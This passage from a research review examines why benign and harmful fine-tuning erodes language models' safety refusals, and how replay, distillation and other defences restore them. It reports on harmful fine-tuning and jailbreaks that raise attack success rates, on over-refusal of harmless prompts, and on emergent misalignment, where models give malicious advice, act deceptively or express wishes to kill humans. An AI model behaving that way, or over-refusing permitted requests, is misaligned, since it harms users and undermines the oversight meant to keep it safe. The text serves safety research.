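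The forgetting view can explain the main result without elasticity. Large gradients usually come from answers to which the model assigns low probability, unlike the self-written answers that did little harm in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. On this view, gradient size would predict erosion because it indicates how far the weights will have to move, while similarity and conflict affect how much of that movement is in directions that matter for refusal. Nobody has yet tested all three predictors on the same examples, models and training settings, which would show whether similarity and conflict improve the prediction once gradient size is accounted for.

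## Losing refusals or learning to comply

A model's attack success rate (ASR) can rise because the model stops refusing or because it learns to give harmful answers. Only the loss of refusals is forgetting in the usual sense. Similarly, a student might stop giving the French word for "dog" because they can't remember it, or because a new teacher wants German and they have picked up a new habit. In the second case, they may still know the French word.

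### What each measure counts

Suppose we give a model 100 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. Before, it refuses 95 and gives harmful answers to 5. Afterwards, it refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 45, and gives useless replies to the other 15, such as code unrelated to the request.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 95% | 40% |
| ASR, if a judge looks for harmful content | 5% | 45% |
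| ASR, if every reply without a refusal phrase counts | 5% | 60% |
| Harmful share of the replies that are not refusals | 100% | 75% |

With a judge that looks for harmful content, ASR is the product of two parts:

ASR = (1 − refusal rate) × (harmful share of the other replies)

This is 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 after. The whole rise comes from the missing refusals, since the model became, if anything, worse at answering (though the 100% rests on only five replies). Scores for broader misbehaviour have a similar weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which these scores varied substantially between judges of the same outputs and did not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

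The 55 refusals may have disappeared because the model lost its tendency to refuse, or because it kept that tendency and acquired a stronger one to answer. The table doesn't show which happened, since the replies could be identical in both cases.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model helps distinguish losing refusals from learning to comply. If the pre-trained model gives harmful answers to 50 of the 100 prompts, losing refusals is enough to explain the 45 harmful answers after fine-tuning. If it gives only 10, fine-tuning has probably taught the model something. But a pre-trained model may give few harmful answers because it follows instructions badly. It is fairer to compare with a model that had the same training in following instructions but none in refusing.

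### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

After fine-tuning on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three benign tasks, models also refused fewer of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Averaged over three task orders, the refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 11.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 13.0% to 3.9% for Mistral-7B. In a control run with different batches and more updates, the rates ended at 8.3% and 4.9%, respectively. In a single task order, the rate for Gemma-2-9B fell from 79.0% to 60.6%.

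On XSTest, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell only slightly, from 4.8% to 3.5% on Llama and to 2.8% on Mistral. It could not have fallen much, since 4.8% of the 250 prompts is only 12.

The fall in refusals of both harmful and harmless requests suggests that the models' general tendency to refuse weakened. If they had learned only to help with harmful requests, their refusals of harmless ones could have stayed the same. If they had only become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they should have refused some harmless prompts more often.

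On 60 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 64% on Llama and from 72% to 15% on Mistral. Suppose a model gives each prompt a risk score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores within each group of prompts are normally distributed. Under this rough model, Llama's threshold rose by about 1.5 standard deviations for harmful prompts and 1.8 for harmless ones. These increases are similar enough that a single shift towards answering could explain most of the drop in refusals in both groups.

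On Mistral, the same calculation gives 1.6 for harmful prompts but 0.6 for harmless ones. Mistral seems to have become less likely to refuse and also worse at limiting its refusals to harmful requests. The estimate is crude because it uses averages over three runs and some of the remaining 3.9% of refusals may be judging errors.

The fall has other possible explanations. Every example in the three tasks trains the models to answer, so they may have learned a habit of answering, which would reduce both kinds of refusal without erasing whatever produced them. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions might also reply to everything with a few words, and a judge that looks for refusals would count those replies as compliance even if they were useless. Short replies can't fully explain the fall, though, because a separate judge found many more harmful answers.

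### A refusal can be outweighed without disappearing

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training adds to a model. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input paired a task with an object to perform it on. Whether an input was safe depended on the pair, as in ordinary English, where "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but harmful with "bomb". The models first learned to carry out the tasks. Safety training then taught them to output a "null" token, which stood for a refusal, whenever the pair was unsafe.

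Safety training changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW was small and acted mainly on unsafe inputs, with almost no effect on safe ones. They also moved the weights gradually from W to W + ΔW and beyond, which increasingly separated the model's internal states for safe and unsafe inputs. Going past W + ΔW made a model with ordinary supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. They found a similar separation between safe and unsafe prompts in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models.

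On this picture, the ability to answer harmful requests stays in place under the safety training. A model that lost ΔW would answer them again without learning anything new. But it is not obvious that harmless data would remove ΔW. In a single layer, training on an input with activations a changes the weights by

−η e aᵀ

where η is the learning rate and e is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The layer's output on another input b then changes by −η e (a · b), which is zero if a and b are perpendicular. If ΔW barely acts on harmless inputs, their activations are nearly perpendicular to the directions to which it responds. Training on harmless inputs should therefore leave the layer's response to those directions almost unchanged. It can still change the response to whatever harmful and harmless prompts have in common, such as being a request from a user.

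Suppose the signs of danger in a harmful prompt add 5 points in favour of refusing, and its being a request adds 3 points in favour of answering. The model refuses by 2 points. If fine-tuning on recipes raises the 3 to 6, the model answers by 1 point, although the danger signal still adds 5. The original model also refuses a harmless prompt that triggers 70% of the danger signal, but only by 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, so a rise from 3 to 4 would end that refusal. This is one reason why wrong refusals might disappear along with justified ones, and sooner.

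In this example, the model has learned to answer without losing what it knew about danger. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their logit-lens scores for refusal words and compliant words. But the scores do not show whether compliance rose or refusal fell, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. To find out, Guo and colleagues would need to compare both groups of words with words unrelated to refusing or complying.

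The single-layer argument is also limited because real fine-tuning changes every layer, and therefore the activations that reach this one. Jain and colleagues tested jailbreaks, not later fine-tuning. They found that successful jailbreaks produce activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW hardly acts on them. Jailbreaks therefore raise ASR without the model forgetting or learning anything, since its weights do not change.

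### When compliance is the training target

A high attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning is not evidence of forgetting, because a model could learn compliant answers even if it had never been trained to refuse. In Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment, comparing the fine-tuned models with the pre-trained one helps to distinguish lost refusals from learned compliance. The pre-trained Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of their instructions harmfully. The chat version did so for 88.9% after fine-tuning on harmful examples and for at most 23.4% after fine-tuning on benign data. Loss of refusals is enough to explain the results for benign data. With harmful data, the model probably learned something more, although part of the 20-point gap between it and the pre-trained model may exist because a chat model answers more reliably.

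The comparison can also suggest that a model learned to comply from harmless training. This may have happened to the Qwen chat model that, after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, seemed more compliant than a Qwen base model.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tries to separate the influence of the new data from the model's own tendency to change. Let S be the probability that the model gives a safe reply. In the simplest case, with a one-token reply, an update changes S by approximately

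ΔS = η S(1 − S)(D + R)

D = (q₊ − q₋) · p

R = −S |q₊|² + (1 − S) |q₋|²

Here p is the distribution of replies in the training data, q₊ is the model's distribution over safe replies, and q₋ is its distribution over unsafe ones. The paper calls D the driving force because it depends on the training data. R is the rebound force, which depends only on the model. It arises because training raises the probability of the target reply and lowers the probability of the replies that the model currently favours.

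The term |q₊|², the sum of the squared probabilities, is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten refusals. If S is 0.9 and the unsafe replies are spread equally over ten openings, R is −0.89 with a single refusal and −0.08 with ten, so a model with varied refusals should lose them more slowly.

To test this, the paper first trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on Alpaca to follow instructions, then taught them refusals. The safety data came in four versions: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, natural safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the same answers rewritten in ten styles. The models were then trained either on unsafe answers or on Alpaca again. In both cases, models with more uniform refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety level. So the effect does not require training on harmful compliance.

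The two forces are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Alpaca trains a model to answer, though the paper treats it as almost neutral, with a small driving force. These models had also been trained on Alpaca before they learned to refuse, so training on it again may have brought back an earlier tendency to answer. The paper also could not measure D and R in a full-sized model, and it describes its experiments as a check on whether the behaviour is consistent with the theory.

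Another of the paper's measurements shows that a model can lose its safe behaviour without fully returning to its earlier state. Gemma-2-2B received safety training and was then trained on unsafe answers until its safety score returned to its starting value. In all three runs with the longest safety training, the model still gave each token of the safe answers about 1.4 times its original probability, on average. It is unclear how much of this remaining effect concerns refusal, because the model may have retained mainly the wording and style of the answers.

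### Emergent misalignment

The distinction between loss and learning is most disputed for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow flawed data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code that the users had not asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or expressed misaligned preferences on unrelated prompts. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did not.

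Weaker refusal alone cannot explain emergent misalignment. Many of the test prompts are harmless, and a safe model would answer them. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the misaligned model also answers, but it suggests robbing a bank. The dispute is over whether the model has lost some broader effect of post-training or has learned to behave badly. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) lists both kinds of explanation among the proposed causes.

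*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the fine-tuned model has lost its safety training. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the chat model, and the chat model after further training on insecure code. In one example, a user asks the model for a wish, and the reply says it would like to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The pre-trained model and the model trained on insecure code gave this reply similar probabilities, while the chat model gave it a much lower one. Giordani reports that the pattern held across datasets and concludes that the harmful behaviour existed before post-training and returned after the training on insecure code.

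Giordani then measured where each model's activations lay on the line from the pre-trained model to the chat model as it processed insecure code. The insecure model's activations stayed close to the chat model's in the early layers and moved towards the pre-trained model's in the deeper ones. Giordani regards this as the strongest evidence up to that point in the paper. But activations can move back towards the pre-trained model's along this line while moving further from them in other directions. The test also used the kind of code on which the insecure model had just been trained, so we would expect its activations to change in any case.

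The evidence from gradients is weaker. Giordani compared the gradients for the insecure code with those for the teaching version, which has the same answers but different user requests. Gradients were often similar within a dataset and often perpendicular or opposed between datasets. However, Giordani first subtracted a mean from the gradients. If this was the mean over both datasets, subtracting it could have created the opposition. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is −1. Giordani does not claim that this analysis alone proves erosion.

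Even if Giordani is right about the model's final state, the process differs from the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989. Their network lost its addition facts while learning other facts that did not contradict them. In Giordani's account, training on insecure code works against the earlier alignment, and the same code does no such damage when a user has a legitimate reason for requesting it. The damage therefore depends on what the model is taught, as it does with harmful fine-tuning.

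Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, treat emergent misalignment as a form of generalisation. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Incorrect advice in any area made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice on the same questions did not. This is hard to explain as accidental forgetting, which we would expect to cause some damage in both cases.

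They then looked for changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. In their account, bad advice teaches the model to act like a certain kind of character.

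Wang and colleagues suggest that narrow training may tap into a representation of the character that the model already has. They trained the autoencoder on pre-training data because they expected the important features to form during pre-training. They therefore agree with Giordani that the material for the bad behaviour probably comes from pre-training, but disagree about whether removing the effects of post-training is enough to bring that behaviour out.

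### Models with no safety training to lose

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had filtered refusals and safety-related questions out of its post-training data, then trained it to answer every query. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of bad replies in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o became after the same training. The model had no safety training to forget, and it was not returning to earlier behaviour, because it had not been broadly misaligned before.

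They also used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and from a helpful-only version of it. Here the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the standard one, so safety training seems to have given some protection. But the helpful-only version still refused requests in some areas, so it is a less clean test than GPT-4o.

A defender of the erosion view could reply that helpful-only models have still learned to be accurate and useful, and that bad advice erodes this learning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* comes closer to answering this. Its experiments gave base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families only the round of Alpaca training, then trained them on 8,192 examples of incorrect or harmful advice. Misalignment rose above its starting level, then fell back towards it when the models were trained on good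 advice. The Llama and Gemma models had no safety training, but the Qwen base model may have had some.

These results make it unlikely that loss of safety training is necessary for emergent misalignment. Such loss could still play a part in chat models, where it could happen alongside learning. Alpaca also teaches some of an assistant's manner, so the base models had some post-training. A more direct test of Giordani's claim would score the replies of pre-trained, helpful-only and misaligned versions of one model on the same harmless questions. If the misaligned version behaved much worse than both others, it must have learned to do so.

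A model might learn such a broad lesson from narrow data partly because the broad lesson is easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* cites work from 2026 in which models trained on different flawed datasets converged on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. According to that work, general misalignment is a more stable solution than giving bad answers on only one subject, and it has a lower loss.

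Emergent misalignment also seems to develop differently from the loss of refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both among the largest. It appeared late, after the models had mastered the coding task, and stopping training early could prevent it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost most of its refusals within the first 25 updates on harmless data. The training settings differed, so the comparison of timing is only suggestive. But if small models often lose their refusals and rarely become emergently misaligned, learning a malicious character probably doesn't explain most of their loss of safety training.

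## What quick recovery of refusals shows

A model that has lost most of its refusals can usually regain them with very little retraining. Guo and colleagues infer from this that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harm intact and disrupts only the link between that representation and refusal. However, neural networks also relearn ordinary skills quickly, and a few examples might teach refusal to a model that never had any safety training.

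### How little retraining it takes

Guo and colleagues retrained their Llama and Qwen models on a few safety examples after benign fine-tuning. For models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0%. For those fine-tuned on 5,000, 50 safety examples were reportedly enough, but Guo and colleagues do not give the final ASR or say whether ten would have worked. At the settings they give for recovery, ten examples amount to about ten weight updates, compared with the 25 that had weakened the models' refusals, and the learning rate was a fifth as high.

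They also restored some refusals without retraining, by starting each reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry". For Llama after training on 100 Alpaca examples, this cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 added safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only one example to restore refusals. They fine-tuned chat models on harmful or harmless data, then trained each for ten epochs on a question about bypassing security checks, paired with a short refusal. An algorithm had picked this example from 256 candidates as the one that best restored the original model's behaviour while preserving performance on the new task.

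| Model and fine-tuning data | ASR at start | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, chat summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B, chat summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
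| Qwen2.5 7B, chat summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Each model's ASR returned to roughly its own starting level, which suggests that part of its original behaviour had survived. If the example had taught the models to refuse everything, all three should have ended near zero, but Mistral ended at 16% to 19%, whether fine-tuning had raised its ASR to 45% or to 98%, and Qwen ended at about 10% in both cases. ASR did end below its starting level in every row, so the example probably taught some new reluctance as well as restoring the old.

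### Savings in ordinary networks

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time. Psychologists call this effect savings, and we can write it as

savings = 1 − (training needed to relearn) / (training needed to learn from scratch)

Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this measure to neural networks in 1989, when they re-examined McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic experiments. A network that gets every old problem wrong may still need much less training to relearn them than a new network needs to learn them.

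In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network on 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the original ones. When they retrained it on only ten of the original pairs, its memory of the other 90 at first improved almost as much. The network had stored each pair across many connections, so correcting the weights for the ten pairs moved those weights back towards values that suited all 100.

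For a simple network, Hinton and Plaut showed that a small amount of retraining on one pair, A, helps another pair, B, by a fraction

(improvement in B from retraining on A) / (improvement in B from retraining on B) = cos φ

where φ is the angle between the weight changes that would most quickly correct A and B. They added that the benefit would be greater if the pairs had something in common. Refusals have a lot in common, since very different harmful requests call for much the same reply. We should therefore expect a few refusals to restore many others, even if safety erosion is ordinary forgetting.

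Larger language models can also regain an ordinary skill quickly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row. Its score at classifying the tone of financial statements was 71.3% just after it learned the task, fell to 0% after later training on science questions, and rose to 62.4% after training on arithmetic, though it had seen no more financial statements. Even guessing should have scored above zero, so the model had probably started to answer in the wrong format.

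### What survives inside the network

Researchers can look for surviving knowledge more directly by training a simple classifier on a network's internal activations. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari, Asadi and colleagues compared the accuracy of the best linear classifier for an old task before and after the network learned a new one. Accuracy often fell only slightly, even when they had done nothing to prevent forgetting. So Guo and colleagues may be seeing a common feature of forgetting when they find that a model's internal signs of harm outlast its refusals.

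Hess (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, objects that losses inside the network look small only because the comparison ignores how much the network learned from the old task. Suppose a classifier scores 60% on a task before the network learns it, 70% afterwards and 62% after the network learns the next task. The classifier has kept most of its accuracy but lost 8 of the 10 points gained from learning the task. Hess found that, when measured against such gains, forgetting inside the network tends to be as catastrophic as forgetting in its outputs.

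The same objection applies to refusal. A model may learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests mainly in pre-training. If so, finding that it still distinguishes them after fine-tuning does not show that any safety training survived. Researchers would need to compare the fine-tuned model with both the chat model and the model before safety training.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for when a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to a task. In their safety experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten identity-shifting conversations from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. After ten weight updates, the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten other instructions. Training the fine-tuned model on these refusals for ten epochs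 lowered the failure rate to 0.77%.

They find it implausible that ten examples could wipe out safety training on more than 100,000. By the same reasoning, ten examples should be too few to create a behaviour, yet the model went from always refusing to almost always obeying. Ten updates can evidently change how this model responds to nearly every harmful instruction, so the return of refusals after ten more does not show that the original training was still there.

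Their experiment with invented biographies is more convincing. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model on half the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken just after the fall and to 96% in copies taken at the end of training.

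Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the model must have kept the facts it seemed to have forgotten. Quick recovery of refusals doesn't show the same thing, because a model that sees ten harmful requests followed by refusals could learn from those examples to refuse harmful requests in general.

We also can't tell from quick recovery where in the model the damage is. Zheng and colleagues trace it mainly to the bottom layers, while Guo and colleagues place it near the output, partly because activation patching had its largest effect there.

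Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more detailed account of how knowledge becomes hidden. They also used invented biographies, but the old and new facts had different sets of possible answers, such as different cities. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned as the model mastered the new ones, and then slowly declined. They divided the change in the model's token scores for each old fact into two parts:

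change in scores = shift common to all the old facts about an attribute + change specific to that fact

Palit and colleagues argue that learning the new facts at first shifts the model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, which favours the new answers but leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. Subtracting this common shift eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

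They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open pre-trained model, on real facts it knew before fine-tuning. They removed the largest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit worked even after training on real products and their manufacturers, a case in which further training alone never brought the old facts back.

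Something similar could happen to refusals. If fine-tuning on Alpaca lowers the refusal margin by about the same amount for every harmful request, training on a few refusals could restore it for all of them. It could also raise the margin too far and make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Inferring the wrong task

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) attribute some forgetting to a change in which task the model infers from a prompt. On this account, the fine-tuned model can still do the old task but is more likely to treat a prompt as a case of the new one. Palit and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that a different prompt can then restore the lost ability.

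We can imagine a model weighing two interpretations of a harmful request, as something to refuse or as something to answer. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of refusing, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of answering by 300. The odds of refusing become 99 to 300, and the model refuses only 25% of the time. If starting the reply with an apology then multiplies the odds of refusing by 100, they become 33 to 1, and the model refuses 97% of the time. In this example, refusals drop and recover without any change in the model's ability to write either kind of reply.

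This fits Guo and colleagues' experiment with the apology. They argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the relevant representations must have survived fine-tuning. But in Qi and colleagues' tests, a similar opening also stopped nearly all harmful answers from the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training to preserve and could have learned from ordinary text how to continue an apology.

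The difference between the two versions of Llama is better evidence. The apology eliminated 59% of harmful answers in the version with 256 added safety examples and 96% in the version with 10,000. Some effect of the longer training therefore probably survived. But if GPT-4o began many of the training refusals with that apology, the effect may be only a tendency to finish the sentence.

### The missing comparisons

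To calculate savings, we need to know how quickly a model with no safety training would learn to refuse from the same examples. Guo and colleagues did not test this. If the fine-tuned model needs ten examples and the model with no safety training needs 200, savings are 95%. If the model with no safety training needs only 12, savings are 17%, and most of the apparent recovery is new learning.

Zhou and colleagues' work on the superficial alignment hypothesis gives a rough idea of how fast that learning can be. Their base model, trained on data with only 13 safety-related examples, refused some malicious requests but not all, whereas Guo and colleagues' models reached a 0% attack success rate with ten. The gap may reflect savings, or differences between the models, training data and tests.

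Guo and colleagues also did not check whether their recovered models refused harmless requests. On their three tests of general ability, most scores changed little or improved. The main exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the versions with 10,000 added safety examples, recovery after full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered BoolQ accuracy by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. Researchers usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model could do well on them and still refuse the same questions in conversation.

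Zheng and colleagues' training may well have caused over-refusal too. One of their ten training prompts asks how to evict a tenant legally, and the reply refuses as though the user had asked about an illegal eviction. Their safety score counts only refusals of harmful instructions, so it could not detect over-refusal. Supervised replay made Mistral refuse many more harmless requests even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included helpful answers in the safety data, so training on refusals alone could easily do the same.

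Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that training on the single refusal doesn't make models refuse everything. In the models they had fine-tuned on school maths, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points after that training. But maths problems don't sound dangerous, so a model could still solve them while refusing harmless questions about security or medicine.

### What recovery could decide

Even with these comparisons, quick recovery would not show why the refusals disappeared, because all three explanations predict it. On the forgetting view, retraining corrects the steepest directions first. If safety training is shallow, retraining only has to change the first few tokens of a response. If the routing account is right, it only has to repair a route near the output.

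The strong version of elasticity, by contrast, holds that fine-tuning returns a model fully to its pre-trained behaviour. If so, the fine-tuned model should relearn refusal no faster than a model that has learned to follow instructions but never to refuse. Clearly faster relearning would count against this version. If both models learned refusal quickly, that would show that refusal is easy to add, but would not explain why it was easy to lose.

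The comparison with plumbing referrals would help here too. If refusals and referrals came back at the same speed, the quick recovery of refusals would be no reason to treat safety as special.

The edit that Palit and colleagues used on OLMo could be a cleaner test because it adds no new refusals. Researchers would remove the largest component of the weight changes from benign fine-tuning, then measure ASR and over-refusal. If both returned to their levels before fine-tuning, and removing a random component had no effect, the refusals would have been hidden rather than erased. Safety erosion would then resemble a kind of forgetting that also affects ordinary facts, although safety training could still be thin.

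## Replay and distillation applied to safety

If training on a few refusals can repair a model after fine-tuning, mixing some into the fine-tuning data might prevent the damage. This method, called replay, should work if safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, and in most experiments it does. But while some versions of replay preserve the model's original behavior, others teach it to refuse more than it ever did.

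### One loss for three methods

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe the main replay methods with a single loss:

L = CE(task examples) + β × CE(replayed examples) + α × MSE(replayed examples)

CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary supervised loss. MSE is the mean squared error between the model's current logits (token scores) and those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. Experience replay, or supervised replay, sets α to 0 and β to 1. Dark Experience Replay (DER, logit distillation on stored examples) sets α to 1 and β to 0. DER++ sets both to 1, and ordinary fine-tuning sets both to 0.

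The task term does nothing to preserve old behaviour. The β term trains the model to give the stored answers, even if the old model would not have given them. The α term trains it to keep its old scores, including those that led to mistakes.

Suppose the old model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 48% of the time. Before the first update, the new model's scores still match the old model's, so the squared error is zero and distillation has no effect. Supervised replay already pushes the refusal's score up, with a gradient proportional to 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the new task then lowers the refusal's probability to 30%, distillation pushes it back towards 48%, while supervised replay pushes it towards 100%.

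*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced DER and DER++ for image classifiers. Both methods store the classifier's scores because these contain more information than correct labels, such as how much a handwritten 2 looks like a 3. They train the classifier to match the raw scores, since converting them to probabilities loses some of that information.

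In principle, distillation can protect the refusal margin well before any refusals fail. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still refuses, and the supervised loss on the refusal rises by only about 0.001. But the gap between the scores for refusing and complying shrinks by about 6.9, which adds to the squared error that distillation minimizes.

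Buzzega and colleagues added the supervised term in DER++ because they collected scores throughout training, and some came from a network biased by its earlier tasks. The safety studies take all their scores from one finished model. In these studies, the supervised term mainly changes behaviour that the model got wrong.

### Six continual-learning methods compared

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned their safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 sentences from film reviews (SST-2) or 10,000 Python tasks. The replay methods could use 250 stored safety examples, or 500 for Python. These examples came from the safety training data, so this was replay in the strict sense.

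Besides DER, they tested five methods:

- Refresh Learning replays refusals with the supervised loss and takes a small step of deliberate unlearning before each update.
- A-GEM computes a gradient on stored refusals and removes any part of the new update that conflicts with it.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data. It keeps the model's final hidden states on the customer's own data close to those of the safety-trained model.
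- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights.
- MagMax combines the weight changes from safety training and fine-tuning afterwards, keeping the larger change for each weight.

The table gives ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by the score on the new task.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8 | 6.2%, 95.4 | 46.4%, 20.7 |
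| DER | 0.5%, 22.0 | 0.7%, 94.4 | 0.5%, 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2%, 22.0 | 0.2%, 87.3 | 0.0%, 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6 | 1.6%, 95.4 | 0.4%, 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4 | 2.1%, 94.5 | 4.3%, 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0%, 22.8 | 2.2%, 90.4 | 9.3%, 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8 | 1.6%, 92.2 | 8.7%, 8.5 |

The three methods that use stored safety data kept ASR below 2% on every task. They lowered maths scores by 2 to 3 points, and Refresh Learning also lowered the film review score by 8 points. The tables omit the safety-trained model's ASR before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether a method kept the model's safety or added to it.

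A-GEM and LwF are the most informative about forgetting because neither trains the model to refuse. When the new gradient g conflicts with the safety gradient s (that is, when g · s is negative), A-GEM replaces g with

g − (g · s / |s|²) s

If g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 2), the result is (3, 0). The update loses the part that would have raised the safety loss and keeps the rest. A model that had never learned to refuse would gain little from this, so A-GEM's low ASR suggests that the method protected something the model already had, and that much of the damage involves gradient conflict at some point in training. The conflict need not be present at the start, because A-GEM recalculates the safety gradient as the weights change.

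Learning without Forgetting (LwF) kept the attack success rate at 4.3% or lower without using any refusal examples. However, it had the lowest maths score of all the methods, so some of its protection may come from learning less during fine-tuning.

If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, we might also expect remedies to rank in the same order as they do for other kinds of forgetting. Replay does well in both settings, but the ranking of LwF differs. Buzzega and colleagues found it worse on average than penalties on weight changes, such as EWC, whereas Alssum and colleagues found that it kept the attack success rate far lower than EWC did after fine-tuning on maths. This is only weak evidence against the forgetting view, because Alssum and colleagues used a different version of LwF that matched hidden states instead of outputs.

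### When the customer's data contain harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They compared DER, A-GEM and LwF with three existing defences. SafeInstr adds safety examples and trains on them with the supervised loss, Lisa also uses safety data during fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA modifies the weight updates. Each table cell lists the results for maths, film reviews and Python, in that order.

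| Method | ASR | Task score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7%, 78.3%, 86.9% | 22.4, 94.5, 20.1 | 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.9% |
| DER | 2.3%, 5.9%, 1.7% | 20.8, 94.3, 19.5 | 14.4%, 8.9%, 16.1% |
| LwF | 2.7%, 2.1%, 4.3% | 20.4, 94.5, 18.3 | 3.0%, 1.4%, 2.1% |
| A-GEM | 16.6%, 15.0%, 6.8% | 20.6, 94.6, 17.7 | not reported |
| SafeInstr | 5.8%, 6.4%, 7.2% | 21.4, 94.7, 19.5 | not reported |
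| Lisa | 1.8%, 6.6%, 1.2% | 20.0, 95.1, 17.1 | 18.0%, 8.5%, 23.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4%, 72.4%, 35.5% | 23.0, 94.7, 18.3 | not reported |

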